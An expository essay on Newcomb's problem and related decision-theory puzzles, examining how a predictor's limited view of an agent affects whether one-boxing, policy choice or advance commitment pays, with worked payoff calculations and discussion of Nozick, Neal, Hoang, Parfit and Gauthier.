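# Policies and Commitments in Newcomb-like Problems Where the Predictor Sees Only Part of the Situation

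## Newcomb's problem, policies, and what a predictor can see

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what will follow. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor has forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

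Philosophers call a problem Newcomb-like when somebody forecasts what an agent will do and the payoffs depend on the forecast. Most discussions specify the predictor's accuracy, such as 90% or 99%, but not the information behind the forecast. A predictor that has examined an agent's character may know nothing of the agent's thinking an hour later, and one that has read the agent's instructions may not know which of them events will trigger. Such gaps affect what the agent should do and how much it gains by committing itself beforehand.

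### One box or two

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes, the bottom row, pays $1,000 more in either column. Decision theorists call this the dominance argument for taking both boxes. One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. The predictor has already acted by the time the agent chooses, so the agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner (1974) handed a magazine column over to Nozick to answer readers' letters, and Nozick offered a variant in which the opaque box is transparent on its far side and someone has been looking into it for a week. Whatever that onlooker sees, they know the agent would get more money by taking both boxes.

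The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the expected payoffs when the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes one box can expect R × $1,000,000. An agent who takes both can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, since the million is there only if the predictor was wrong. At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

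People disagree about whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; the rest proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes, by 39.0% to 31.2% in a 2020 survey, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The usual answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem is odd because it rewards irrationality, since every one-boxer who finds a million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects to two-boxing on different grounds. Agents who have settled on both boxes already expect about $1,000, so the only aim they can give for their choice is to get more than they would have got by one-boxing, and the paper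 denies that this aim is intelligible. That seems too strong, since people who carry umbrellas in the rain also aim to be drier than they would have been without them.

### Evidence, causes, acts and policies

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nozick's column illustrates the difference with a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. The son would slightly prefer being an academic to being a baseball player. If he applies EDT in the simplest way, he plays baseball, because choosing an academic career would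 be evidence that he has the gene. If he applies CDT, he becomes an academic, because his choice of career can't change who his father was.

Nozick called the baseball reasoning "perfectly wild", and few would disagree. (The example is imperfect because the son's liking for scholarship already gives him most of the evidence that his choice would.) One-boxers need to explain why Newcomb's problem is different. Nozick also conceded that a clear case can't decide an unclear one by itself, because whatever makes the unclear case hard might be a reason to decide it differently.

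Both theories rank acts. An act is a single thing done on a single occasion, such as leaving home with an umbrella this morning. A policy is a rule that gives an act, or the chances of each act, for each thing the agent might observe. For example, a policy might be to take the umbrella under a grey sky, leave it under a clear one, and toss a coin if the sky is in between. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe agents that search over whole policies instead of acts. Such an agent is updateless, which means it picks the policy that looks best before any observation and keeps to it afterwards. A policy that is best by that standard is ex ante optimal. An updateful agent chooses each act by its expected value given everything it has observed so far.

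The two kinds of agent behave alike in the umbrella case but differently in a card game from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability x that the card is high, and Alice loses x² dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he knows how she thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. An updateful Alice shows it, Bob's probability that the card is high drops to zero, and she loses nothing. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. The updateless Alice therefore hides her low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents in this case.

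The updateful Alice could get the same result with a commitment, meaning an earlier event that fixes a later act or changes its payoff, so that the agent no longer chooses freely. Before drawing her card, she might leave a dollar with a friend, who keeps it if Alice shows the card. Showing a low card then saves her 25 cents but costs her a dollar, so she hides it. This works only if Bob knows about the arrangement. If he doesn't, he still assumes every hidden card is high, and Alice loses a dollar whatever she draws, which is twice her average loss without a commitment.

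Demski and Garrabrant sum up updateless choice as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. They note that its main weakness is that the earlier self must have foreseen the situation, and a realistic agent keeps encountering possibilities it had never considered.

### The predictor's view

A simple model covers all these problems. The predictor sees only part of the world. This part, called its view, is everything its forecast can depend on, such as the agent's traits, the agent's policy, or parts of the agent's surroundings. The agent observes something, which may be inside or outside that view, and acts according to its policy. The forecast may be wrong, and the forecast and the act together determine the payoff.

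So if two situations look the same to the predictor, each forecast is equally likely in both. If an agent thinks harder, notices something, or signs a contract, and the predictor sees none of this, the box is as likely to be full as before.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem in much this way, with the forecast depending on the agent's decision rule and not on its act. In the standard problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the forecast, so its policy is a single number, the probability p that it takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues treat a randomized policy as a deterministic policy for an agent that first observes a source of randomness. If the predictor cannot see that source or foresee its outcome, the agent has private randomness. Nozick excludes this by having the predictor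 leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose by a random event. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated and compares it to a rule against using logarithms while deliberating.

### When raising p pays

Let q(p) be the chance that the predictor fills the opaque box when the agent one-boxes with chance p. The agent gets whatever is in the opaque box in any case, and gets the extra $1,000 only when it takes both. Its expected payoff in dollars is therefore

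1,000,000 q(p) + 1,000 (1 − p).

Raising p by one percentage point costs the agent $10. To earn that back, the chance of a full box must rise by at least a thousandth of a percentage point, so raising p pays only where the slope of q exceeds 0.001. The slope measures the predictor's responsiveness, which is how much the predicted chance of an act rises when a stated kind of change raises its actual chance.

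Now take a predictor of accuracy R whose forecasts follow the agent's policy. With chance p the agent is headed for one box, and the predictor gets this right with chance R. With chance 1 − p the agent is headed for both, and the predictor wrongly expects one box with chance 1 − R. Adding these gives

q(p) = R p + (1 − R)(1 − p) = (1 − R) + (2R − 1) p.

The slope is 2R − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when R exceeds 0.5005. Because q is a straight line here, the best policy is to one-box for certain when R is above this threshold and to two-box for certain when R is below it. At the threshold, every p does equally well. If q curves or jumps, the slope only shows the effect of small changes in p, so the agent has to compare the total expected payoffs of different policies.

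*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same line for q in a simulation with prizes of 10 and 1. One-boxing is then better only if the slope exceeds one tenth, which requires an accuracy R above 0.55. The paper's program, which chooses among policies, one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

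In these formulas, R is the predictor's accuracy against agents whose p is 0 or 1. Against an agent who tosses a fair private coin, even a predictor that reads policies perfectly will guess the act correctly only half the time. So a poor record at predicting acts doesn't show that q is flat.

For the standard prizes, the threshold is barely better than guessing. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Yet at 0.6 the slope is 0.2, two hundred times what the condition requires, and the expected payoffs are $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Neal, who argues for taking both boxes in any version we could stage with present technology, thinks Nozick misjudged people and that many would take one box at 0.6. If Neal is right, the two camps disagree about whether 2R − 1 is the right slope to use, and the size of R seldom explains their disagreement.

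### What is supposed to change p

An agent's chance of one-boxing can go up for different reasons, and the predictor won't respond to all of them in the same way. Suppose a predictor reads an agent's settled disposition with accuracy 0.9, and agents nearly always act as they are disposed to. The average payoffs are then as follows.

| | Disposed to one-box | Disposed to two-box |
| --- | --- | --- |
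| Agent takes one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

An EDT agent compares $900,000 with $101,000 because its act is evidence of its disposition. A CDT agent's disposition is already fixed at the moment of choice, so it compares figures within a column and finds that taking both boxes gains $1,000. An agent that can still shape its disposition before the predictor looks is choosing between columns. In that case a CDT agent also prefers the left-hand column, because its disposition will affect the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of CDT on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box.

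The highest payoff in the table is $901,000, for an agent who changes its mind without the predictor seeing it, and some of the magazine's readers tried to get it. They would resolve to take one box if the predictor had not yet made its forecast, and a few hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute. Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor. Whether they did depends on what the predictor can see. If it can see how such resolutions usually end, these readers belong in the right-hand column.

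A last-minute change of mind has a responsiveness of zero, because the predictor has already looked. Going from p = 0 to p = 1 at that point loses $1,000. The same change made early, in the disposition that the predictor reads, has a responsiveness of 0.8 and gains $799,000. An outside intervention could have any responsiveness between these two values, depending on how much of it the predictor foresees. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one might measure the quantities that CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording what they earn. They add that the assignment has to come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. In such a trial, the boxes would be full equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers would earn $1,000 more on average. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a much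 wider intervention, which imposes one decision theory on a whole population.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with an everyday example. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is a superb judge of character. A single theft that happens by a random fluke may not affect the interviewer's opinion, because nothing in the applicant's character would have predicted it. A settled readiness to steal would lead the interviewer to reject the applicant, even though the act is the same.

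MacDermott and colleagues state precisely how the theories disagree. EDT conditions on the act, treating it as news. CDT intervenes on the act, which removes the act's dependence on the decision rule that would normally have produced it. Functional decision theory, a newer rival, intervenes on the decision rule itself. In Newcomb's problem, under EDT, the probability that the box is full is 2R − 1 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Under CDT, the act makes no difference to that probability. Under functional decision theory, the difference is again 2R − 1, but it is a causal effect of the decision rule. EDT and policy choice therefore agree here, but they can disagree once the agent has seen something that bears on the prediction.

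An agent that learns from experience won't necessarily find the best policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a version with 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, where the chance that the opaque box is full equals p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's expected payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. Bell and colleagues consider learning programs that estimate what each act earns under their current policy and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. They show that if such a program settles on any policy here, it settles on two-boxing, which earns 5, when always one-boxing would earn 10.

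The timing of a commitment matters for the same reason. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, though either would do better still by defecting against a cooperator. Before the copying, a CDT program would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it would not do so, even though its preferences are the same, because its rewrite no longer affects the other program.

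### What a predictor may miss

A predictor can be very responsive to one kind of change in p and blind to another. It may fail to see:

- the agent's later deliberation, because it examined the agent before the agent had thought the matter through;
- part of the policy, because it checks what the agent would do after one observation and not after another;
- what the agent has observed, so that it knows the whole policy but not which part of it applies;
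- the outcome of a private coin, although it knows the odds;
- details of the agent that its model or simulation leaves out or gets wrong;
- a third party, someone other than the agent and the predictor, who has bound the agent or changed its payoffs.

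## A predictor that sees signs of character but not the deliberation

Neal describes a predictor for Newcomb's problem that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could set up today, although many philosophers treat the problem as science fiction. Each participant first waits in an examination room, where the predictor may measure their height or brain volume and look into their history. The predictor then forecasts their choice and fills the boxes. Next, the participant moves to another room, where they have pencil, paper and ample time to decide whether to take one box or both.

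Neal insists that the person have ample time to deliberate after the prediction, so the predictor sees none of the deliberation. One philosopher has suggested building a predictor that uses brain recordings, which can reveal some decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of making them, but such a device would detect the end of the deliberation.

### Forecasting by category

The predictor sorts people into categories. One illustration uses four yes-or-no attributes, which give 16 categories: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. An attribute can help the predictor forecast a choice without influencing that choice. For example, height probably has little influence, but it correlates with sex, which might have some.

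The predictor also needs to know what share of each category takes one box. It can't just ask, because people often act differently from how they say they would. Instead, Neal's predictor uses fake evidence to convince a sample of people that they face a predictor of accuracy R, and records what they do. If the records would allow forecasts of accuracy R, the real rounds can begin. If not, the predictor tries again with new people and a lower R, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

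In one worked example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Both accuracies become 77.0% if it instead forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

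Neal invented these figures to illustrate the method. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who in 1992 falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. Of these participants, 65% took one box. Looking back at the answers, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly classified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal points out that these rates are probably too high, because the rule was picked using the same 40 people. But EDT and CDT recommend different choices at any accuracy above 50.05%, and it would be surprising if a predictor couldn't exceed that using personal history and a few measurements.

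A predictor can be highly accurate while seeing very little about each person. In another of Neal's examples, nine people in ten belong to a category in which nobody takes one box, and the rest belong to one in which 40% do. The predictor can reach 94.1% accuracy by forecasting two boxes for everyone in the large category and one box for 94.1% of people in the small one, although most of them will take both. Within the small category, one-boxers average about $941,000 and two-boxers about $942,000. A person's category is the only fact about them that affects the forecast, so its responsiveness to a change in one participant's own chance of one-boxing is zero.

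### What the participants may know

A participant who knew all this about the small category would take both boxes, even if they were an EDT agent, because the opaque box has a 94.1% chance of being full whatever they do. Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing a participant knows should change the probability that the forecast is right, given the choice they make. A story by Viger and colleagues breaks this condition. In it, a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty.

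If participants know less, the conflict between EDT and CDT returns. People who don't know their own category, perhaps because it depends on brain volume or a gene, should expect the forecast to be right with probability R whichever choice they make. Others may know their category but not how its members choose, so their own choice gives them a sample of one. Someone who takes one box should raise their estimate of how common one-boxing is in their category, and with it the probability that the predictor expected one box. Neal calculates the probability such a person should assign to the forecast being right when the overall accuracy is 0.7 and they start with no leaning either way. With two equally large categories, it is exactly 0.7. If the categories hold 80% and 20% of the population, it is 0.717 for someone in the larger one and 0.631 for someone in the smaller one.

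Participants also know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. They may have developed a headache while deliberating, or thought of what seems a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes. Neal models this with another set of categories that only the participant can see. In one case, someone whose private category covers a fifth of the population should estimate the predictor's accuracy at 0.562.

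In the most lopsided case in Neal's tables, a participant with strong prior opinions about how people choose should put the predictor's accuracy at 0.769 after taking one box and at 0.287 after taking both. By Neal's standard this is no longer a proper Newcomb problem, but an EDT agent would still take one box. The chance of a full box is 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, a difference worth $56,000, compared with the $1,000 in the transparent box. EDT and CDT agree only if the participant knows very nearly everything the forecast depends on.

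### The case for taking both boxes

Neal starts from an example with the same structure as Nozick's gene for scholarship. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and nearly everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should then smoke. Defenders of EDT usually reach the same answer by saying that smokers already notice a craving, which is evidence of the lesion, so lighting a cigarette gives them no further evidence. Neal blocks this reply by changing the story so that everybody has the same craving and the lesion instead affects which decision rule people use. Those who have it tend to reason like CDT agents and smoke. People can no longer learn from their craving whether they have the lesion, so an EDT agent abstains. Neal thinks that smoking is still the right choice, for the same reason as before.

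The next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. It finds out what most of them do. If most take one box, it puts a million in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Participants know that the majority is 80% but not which choice the majority makes. A participant who begins with even odds and then takes one box should put the chance that most people take one box at

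(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

An EDT agent therefore expects $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both. Yet the opaque boxes in Toronto are either all full or all empty, and two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in both cases, so one-boxers can't use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against them.

This is the best part of Neal's argument, but it depends on comparing people within one city. If the predictor plays the same game in two cities of equal size, one with 80% one-boxers and the other with 20%, then four fifths of all one-boxers live where the boxes are full. One-boxers average $800,000 across the two cities and two-boxers average $201,000. In the worked example, where the predictor is 77.0% accurate, one-boxers likewise average $770,000 overall and two-boxers $231,000, but two-boxers are $1,000 ahead within each category. A CDT agent compares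 people within a city or category because choosing one box doesn't change which group anyone is in, while an EDT agent who doesn't know which city they are in compares people across both.

For the standard problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor forecasts their choices with an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps from library records or bowling scores. Countless influences could link a participant's choice to the forecast. If the participant knew exactly which ones did, Neal argues, it would be clear that they should take both boxes. That is true for every possible set of links, so they should also take both when they don't know the links. (The argument covers only forecasts by category. Neal recommends one box when the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts.)

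### How one-boxers reply

John Pollock made a similar argument about a predictor that reads a single gene. Participants can take a genetic test, free in one version and $500 in another. Those who learn their variant should take both boxes, whichever variant it is, so Pollock concluded that participants who skip the test should too. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that the test changes the problem, because a participant's choice is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not after it. Assuming that this makes no practical difference already presupposes that EDT is wrong.

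Neal finds this unpersuasive because EDT agents seem willing to pay for a test even when they'll do the same thing whatever the result. Whether they would pay depends on what they already believe. Suppose a predictor with accuracy 0.9 fills half of all opaque boxes, and a test reveals its forecast. An EDT agent with no idea what it will do expects $900,000 from taking one box untested, but only $501,000 from taking the test and then both boxes, so it would refuse even a free test. Another agent might already treat its own firm intention to one-box as evidence that the box is full. It expects $901,000 from taking the test and then both boxes, which is $1,000 more than from one-boxing untested, so it would pay up to $1,000 for a result that won't affect its choice. Neal's complaint is fair against this second agent, but the first agent's refusal of free information isn't very attractive either.

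Ahmed also relies on the fact that one-boxers do better. Adam Elga's dialogue *newcomb university* quotes Ahmed as holding that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. When the predictor forecasts by category, one-boxers do better on average across the population but not within any category, so the argument persuades only people who already accept the comparison across categories.

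Nate Soares gives a different reply in *notes on can you control the past*. He describes a predictor called Omicron that can't work out what picture someone will draw but can easily tell whether they'll one-box. Omicron needs to model only the procedure that the person applies to a simple problem, not the whole person, and the box is full because that procedure leads to one-boxing.

This reply may apply even to Neal's predictor, which learned what each category does by watching a sample of its members. Suppose 2% of a category reason exactly as the agent does, and the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the category's share of one-boxers. If that way of reasoning leads to one box instead of two, the share rises by two percentage points. Each person who reasons that way then gains $20,000 in expectation and gives up $1,000. A functional decision theorist can count the $20,000,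 but a CDT agent can't, because the predictor took its sample long ago. If nobody in the sample reasoned as the agent does, Soares's reply gives no reason to take one box.

### When the predictor knows more than the agent

Neal's participants can treat their own choice as evidence about the prediction only because the predictor has information they lack. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out how much more the predictor has to know. Hoang splits the agent into a part that holds beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, and a part that decides. The first part isn't certain what the second will do.

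The predictor starts from the same prior beliefs as the agent and has all of the agent's data, plus some more. It calculates a probability w that the agent will take one box, then tosses a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability w. The agent doesn't know w. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box. Because the predictor knows everything the agent knows, the agent should expect w to equal p on average. Let v be the variance of w under the agent's beliefs, which measures how far w might lie from p.

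For a given w, the chance that the agent takes one box and finds it full is w × w. The average of this over all the values w might have is p² + v. Dividing by p gives the chance of a full box given that the agent takes one box, which is

p + v/p.

The same steps, starting from w(1 − w), give the chance of a full box given that the agent takes both:

p − v/(1 − p).

The difference between these is v/(p(1 − p)). Taking one box has the higher conditional expectation, or at least an equal one, when

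small prize / large prize ≤ v/(p(1 − p)).

The left side is 0.001 for the standard prizes. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent thinks w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Then v is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, so the agent should take one box. If the agent instead thinks w is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, v is 0.0001 and the right side is 0.0004, so the agent should take both boxes. The answer switches when the two possible values of w are each about 1.6 percentage points from 0.5.

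If the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, v is zero and the agent should take both boxes. More data can raise v but never lower it, and the right side approaches 1 for a predictor that is nearly certain about everyone. Hoang's predictor needn't be superhuman, since a philosopher who has put the problem to generations of students might know how a new student will answer before the student does.

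Hoang ranks acts by their conditional expectations, as EDT does, so an EDT agent can use the theorem to decide when to take one box. A CDT agent can accept the proof and still take both boxes, so the theorem doesn't settle whether EDT or CDT is correct.

A predictor that doesn't see the deliberation also violates the theorem's assumption that the predictor has all of the agent's data. Hoang leaves open what happens when the predictor and the agent each know something the other doesn't, but expects the same pattern to hold, with one-boxing looking better the more the predictor knows relative to the agent. Neal's private categories are small examples of this. The participant who knows something unusual about their own deliberation trusts the forecast less, at 0.562 instead of 0.7, but still far more than EDT requires for one-boxing.

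An agent might notice, halfway through deliberating, that it leans strongly towards taking both boxes. If the predictor could have detected only this leaning, the final choice provides no further evidence about the prediction, and an EDT agent will take both boxes. In a discussion of the prisoner's dilemma that Neal quotes, Ahmed answers that two people may share a way of deliberating as well as an initial leaning. Nobody can know how their own deliberation will end until it does, so the choice still provides evidence.

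### Committing before the predictor looks

A CDT agent doesn't choose an act for the evidence it gives about the prediction, but it would influence the prediction if it could. In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess (2004) divides the problem into two stages. In the first, the predictor hasn't yet gathered all the information it will use, so the agent can still affect whether the million goes into the box. Burgess advises the agent to commit to one-boxing at this stage, and advises an agent in the second stage to take both boxes. This advice is consistent, but no agent can follow both parts in the same game, because an agent that plans to take both boxes later hasn't really committed to one-boxing, and one that has really committed can't take both later.

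Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent should commit itself before the prediction if it can. But the commitment turns the agent's later self into an automaton, so this doesn't show that one-boxing is right for an agent that still has a choice. Schwarz found that many students who favoured one box were reasoning from the benefits of commitment. After some discussion, they agreed that the same reasoning supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent would take both in that case, so the students weren't reasoning as EDT agents.

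One stage gives way to the next when the predictor gathers its information, which may be long before it fills the box. An agent that signs a binding contract between those two times is too late to affect the prediction. An agent that isn't sure whether the predictor has looked yet can weigh the odds. Suppose a commitment raises the chance of a full box from 0.1 to 0.9 if the predictor hasn't looked yet, and has no effect otherwise. If c is the probability that it hasn't looked, committing gains $800,000 × c on average and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile when c is above 1 in 800.

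A CDT agent that can rewrite its decision rule at noon behaves like the program that rewrites itself only before the copying. It will change the rule so that it takes one box against predictors that examine it after noon. It will still take both boxes against predictors that examined it earlier, even if they foresaw the rewriting, because the rewriting didn't cause their forecasts.

Some philosophers deny that the later stage gives the agent a fresh choice. Neal cites Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that thinking about the problem only reveals a view the person already had, and Viger and colleagues, who treat the choice as the result of a process that began before the prediction. Neal answers that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. Each side could be right about different people. If Spohn is right about an agent, the predictor loses little by not seeing the deliberation,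 but that doesn't give the agent a way to change the forecast.

If a predictor reads people's DNA at birth, they have no chance to commit before the prediction. Imagine that half of all people carry a certain gene, that 90% of carriers take both boxes, and that 90% of non-carriers take one. The predictor fills the opaque box only for non-carriers. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether they carry the gene expects the familiar $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so they take one. But in a trial that randomly binds adults to taking one box or both, like the one MacDermott and colleagues describe, half of each group would have a full box. The one-boxers would average $500,000 and the two-boxers $501,000.

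If people could choose whether to sign a binding contract, those without the gene would probably be more willing to sign. The signers would end up richer than everyone else, even though the contract had no effect on anybody's box. So the wealth of people who commit is poor evidence that commitment works, unless something unrelated to the forecast determined who committed.

Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't help here either, because the forecast depends on the gene and no policy changes the gene. An agent that ranks policies by what they are evidence of will take one box, since adopting that policy is a sign of lacking the gene, while an agent that ranks them by their effects will take both boxes.

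### Parfit's hitchhiker

In 1984, Derek Parfit described a case in which the predictor looks at an agent's character and the agent acts much later. A traveller is stranded in a desert with no money. A passing driver, who cares only about being paid, offers a lift home in return for a reward on arrival. The traveller is a hopeless liar, so the driver can tell whether a promise to pay is sincere. Once home, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. A traveller who would then refuse can't make a convincing promise, so the driver leaves them behind.

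Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the reward is $1,000. The driver judges travellers correctly with chance R and rescues those who seem likely to pay. A traveller disposed to pay can expect R × $999,000, since they pay only if rescued. One disposed to refuse can expect (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9 these come to $899,100 and $100,000, and the disposition to pay is better whenever R is above about 0.50025.

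The traveller knows how the forecast came out before having to choose, which isn't so in Newcomb's problem. At the front door, refusing to pay is no longer evidence of being stuck in the desert. An updateful EDT agent keeps the $1,000, as a CDT agent does, and a good judge of character would rescue neither. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes the same point about Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where agents of both kinds tend to end up poor. (Parfit and others who call an agent "transparent" mean that people can predict it, as Greene notes, and not that it can see into the boxes.)

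A commitment would solve the traveller's problem if it came early enough. Before the driver decides on the rescue, the traveller could hand over a $2,000 watch, which the driver will return in exchange for the reward. Paying at the front door is then in the traveller's own interest, so the driver doesn't need to judge the traveller's character. Handing over the watch during the drive home gains the traveller nothing, because the driver has already decided on the rescue.

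### Gauthier's translucent agents

David Gauthier asked in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) whether a disposition like the honest traveller's would benefit the people who have it in a whole population. People meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. A "straight maximizer" always does what is best for itself given what the other player does, so it defects. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with anyone it takes to be another constrained maximizer and defects against everyone else. In a series of dilemmas of known length, both kinds may cooperate for a while, but only a constrained maximizer will cooperate in the last round, so it is not just a more far-sighted egoist.

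Gauthier's agents are "translucent", meaning that others can read their disposition some of the time. If everyone could always read everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. Their disposition would gain them nothing if nobody could read it.

A player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each player gets u'' if both cooperate and u' if both defect, where 0 < u' < u'' < 1. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, q the chance that a straight maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet, and r the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

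| | Meets a constrained maximizer (chance r) | Meets a straight maximizer (chance 1 − r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained maximizer | u'' with chance p, otherwise u' | 0 with chance q, otherwise u' |
| Straight maximizer | 1 with chance q, otherwise u' | u' |

Everyone gets u' unless something in the table changes it. The expected payoffs are therefore

constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

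straight: u' + rq(1 − u').

The constrained disposition does better when rp(u'' − u') exceeds rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives the condition in Gauthier's book:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

With u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the bound is 2 + 1 = 3, so they must recognise each other more than three times as often as straight maximizers exploit them. At p = 2/3 and q = 1/5, the ratio is 3.33, and constrained maximizers average 0.411 against 0.400 for straight maximizers. If q rises to 1/4, constrained maximizers average less than straight ones, 0.403 against 0.417.

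The bound rises to 11 if cooperators make up only a tenth of the population, and it never drops below 2 even if nearly everyone is a cooperator. Gauthier's calculation therefore doesn't explain how the disposition could get started among a few people who read each other only moderately well.

Only the ratio of p to q matters, not their size. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.009, constrained maximizers still do better, but only slightly, because most meetings end in mutual defection, which gives everyone the same payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the difference between two probabilities matters instead, because one-boxing always costs $1,000.

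If each player reads the other correctly with chance a, independently, then p is a² and q is 1 − a, so a must be above 0.79 for the ratio of p to q to exceed 3. This leaves out the meetings in which only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other. In those meetings, one exploits the other by mistake, and their average payoff is 1/2, more than the 1/3 each would get if both defected. Counting these meetings lowers the threshold to 0.75. That is still far above the 0.5005 of Newcomb's problem, because cooperating here risks a loss as large as the possible gain, while a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a chance at a million. The calculation also assumes that p and q are fixed. If straight maximizers learn to imitate the signs of a cooperative character, q will rise, and the cooperative disposition may no longer be advantageous.

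### Does a useful disposition make its acts rational?

Gauthier concluded from results like this that a disposition is rational if no other disposition would lead to choices with a higher expected payoff, and that acts expressing a rational disposition are themselves rational. Most critics accept the calculation but reject the claim about acts. Being irrational can be useful, especially if others know about it. Schwarz illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so if they are rational they both confess and serve five years each. They would serve one year each if they were irrational and stayed silent.

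The objection is clearer in a sillier example, where a rich eccentric who is a good judge of character gives $1,000 to anyone who seems likely to burn a $10 note the next day. You gain by being the kind of person who would burn the note. But by the next day the money is already in the bank, and burning the note just loses $10. A constrained maximizer that has correctly recognised another one is in a similar position. The signs of its character have already won its partner's trust, so it gets 2/3 by cooperating and would get 1 by exploiting its partner.

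Greene thinks the disagreement is about whether an experiment should vary the act or the agent's whole decision theory. Varying the act favours two-boxing, while varying the theory favours one-boxing. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone can favour one-boxing without rejecting causal reasoning. Greene prefers to judge theories by their results, and cites a game in which two people win if they name the same side of a coin. They would win half the time by choosing at random, but most people say "heads" and so win more often, although no axiom of rational choice picks out heads.

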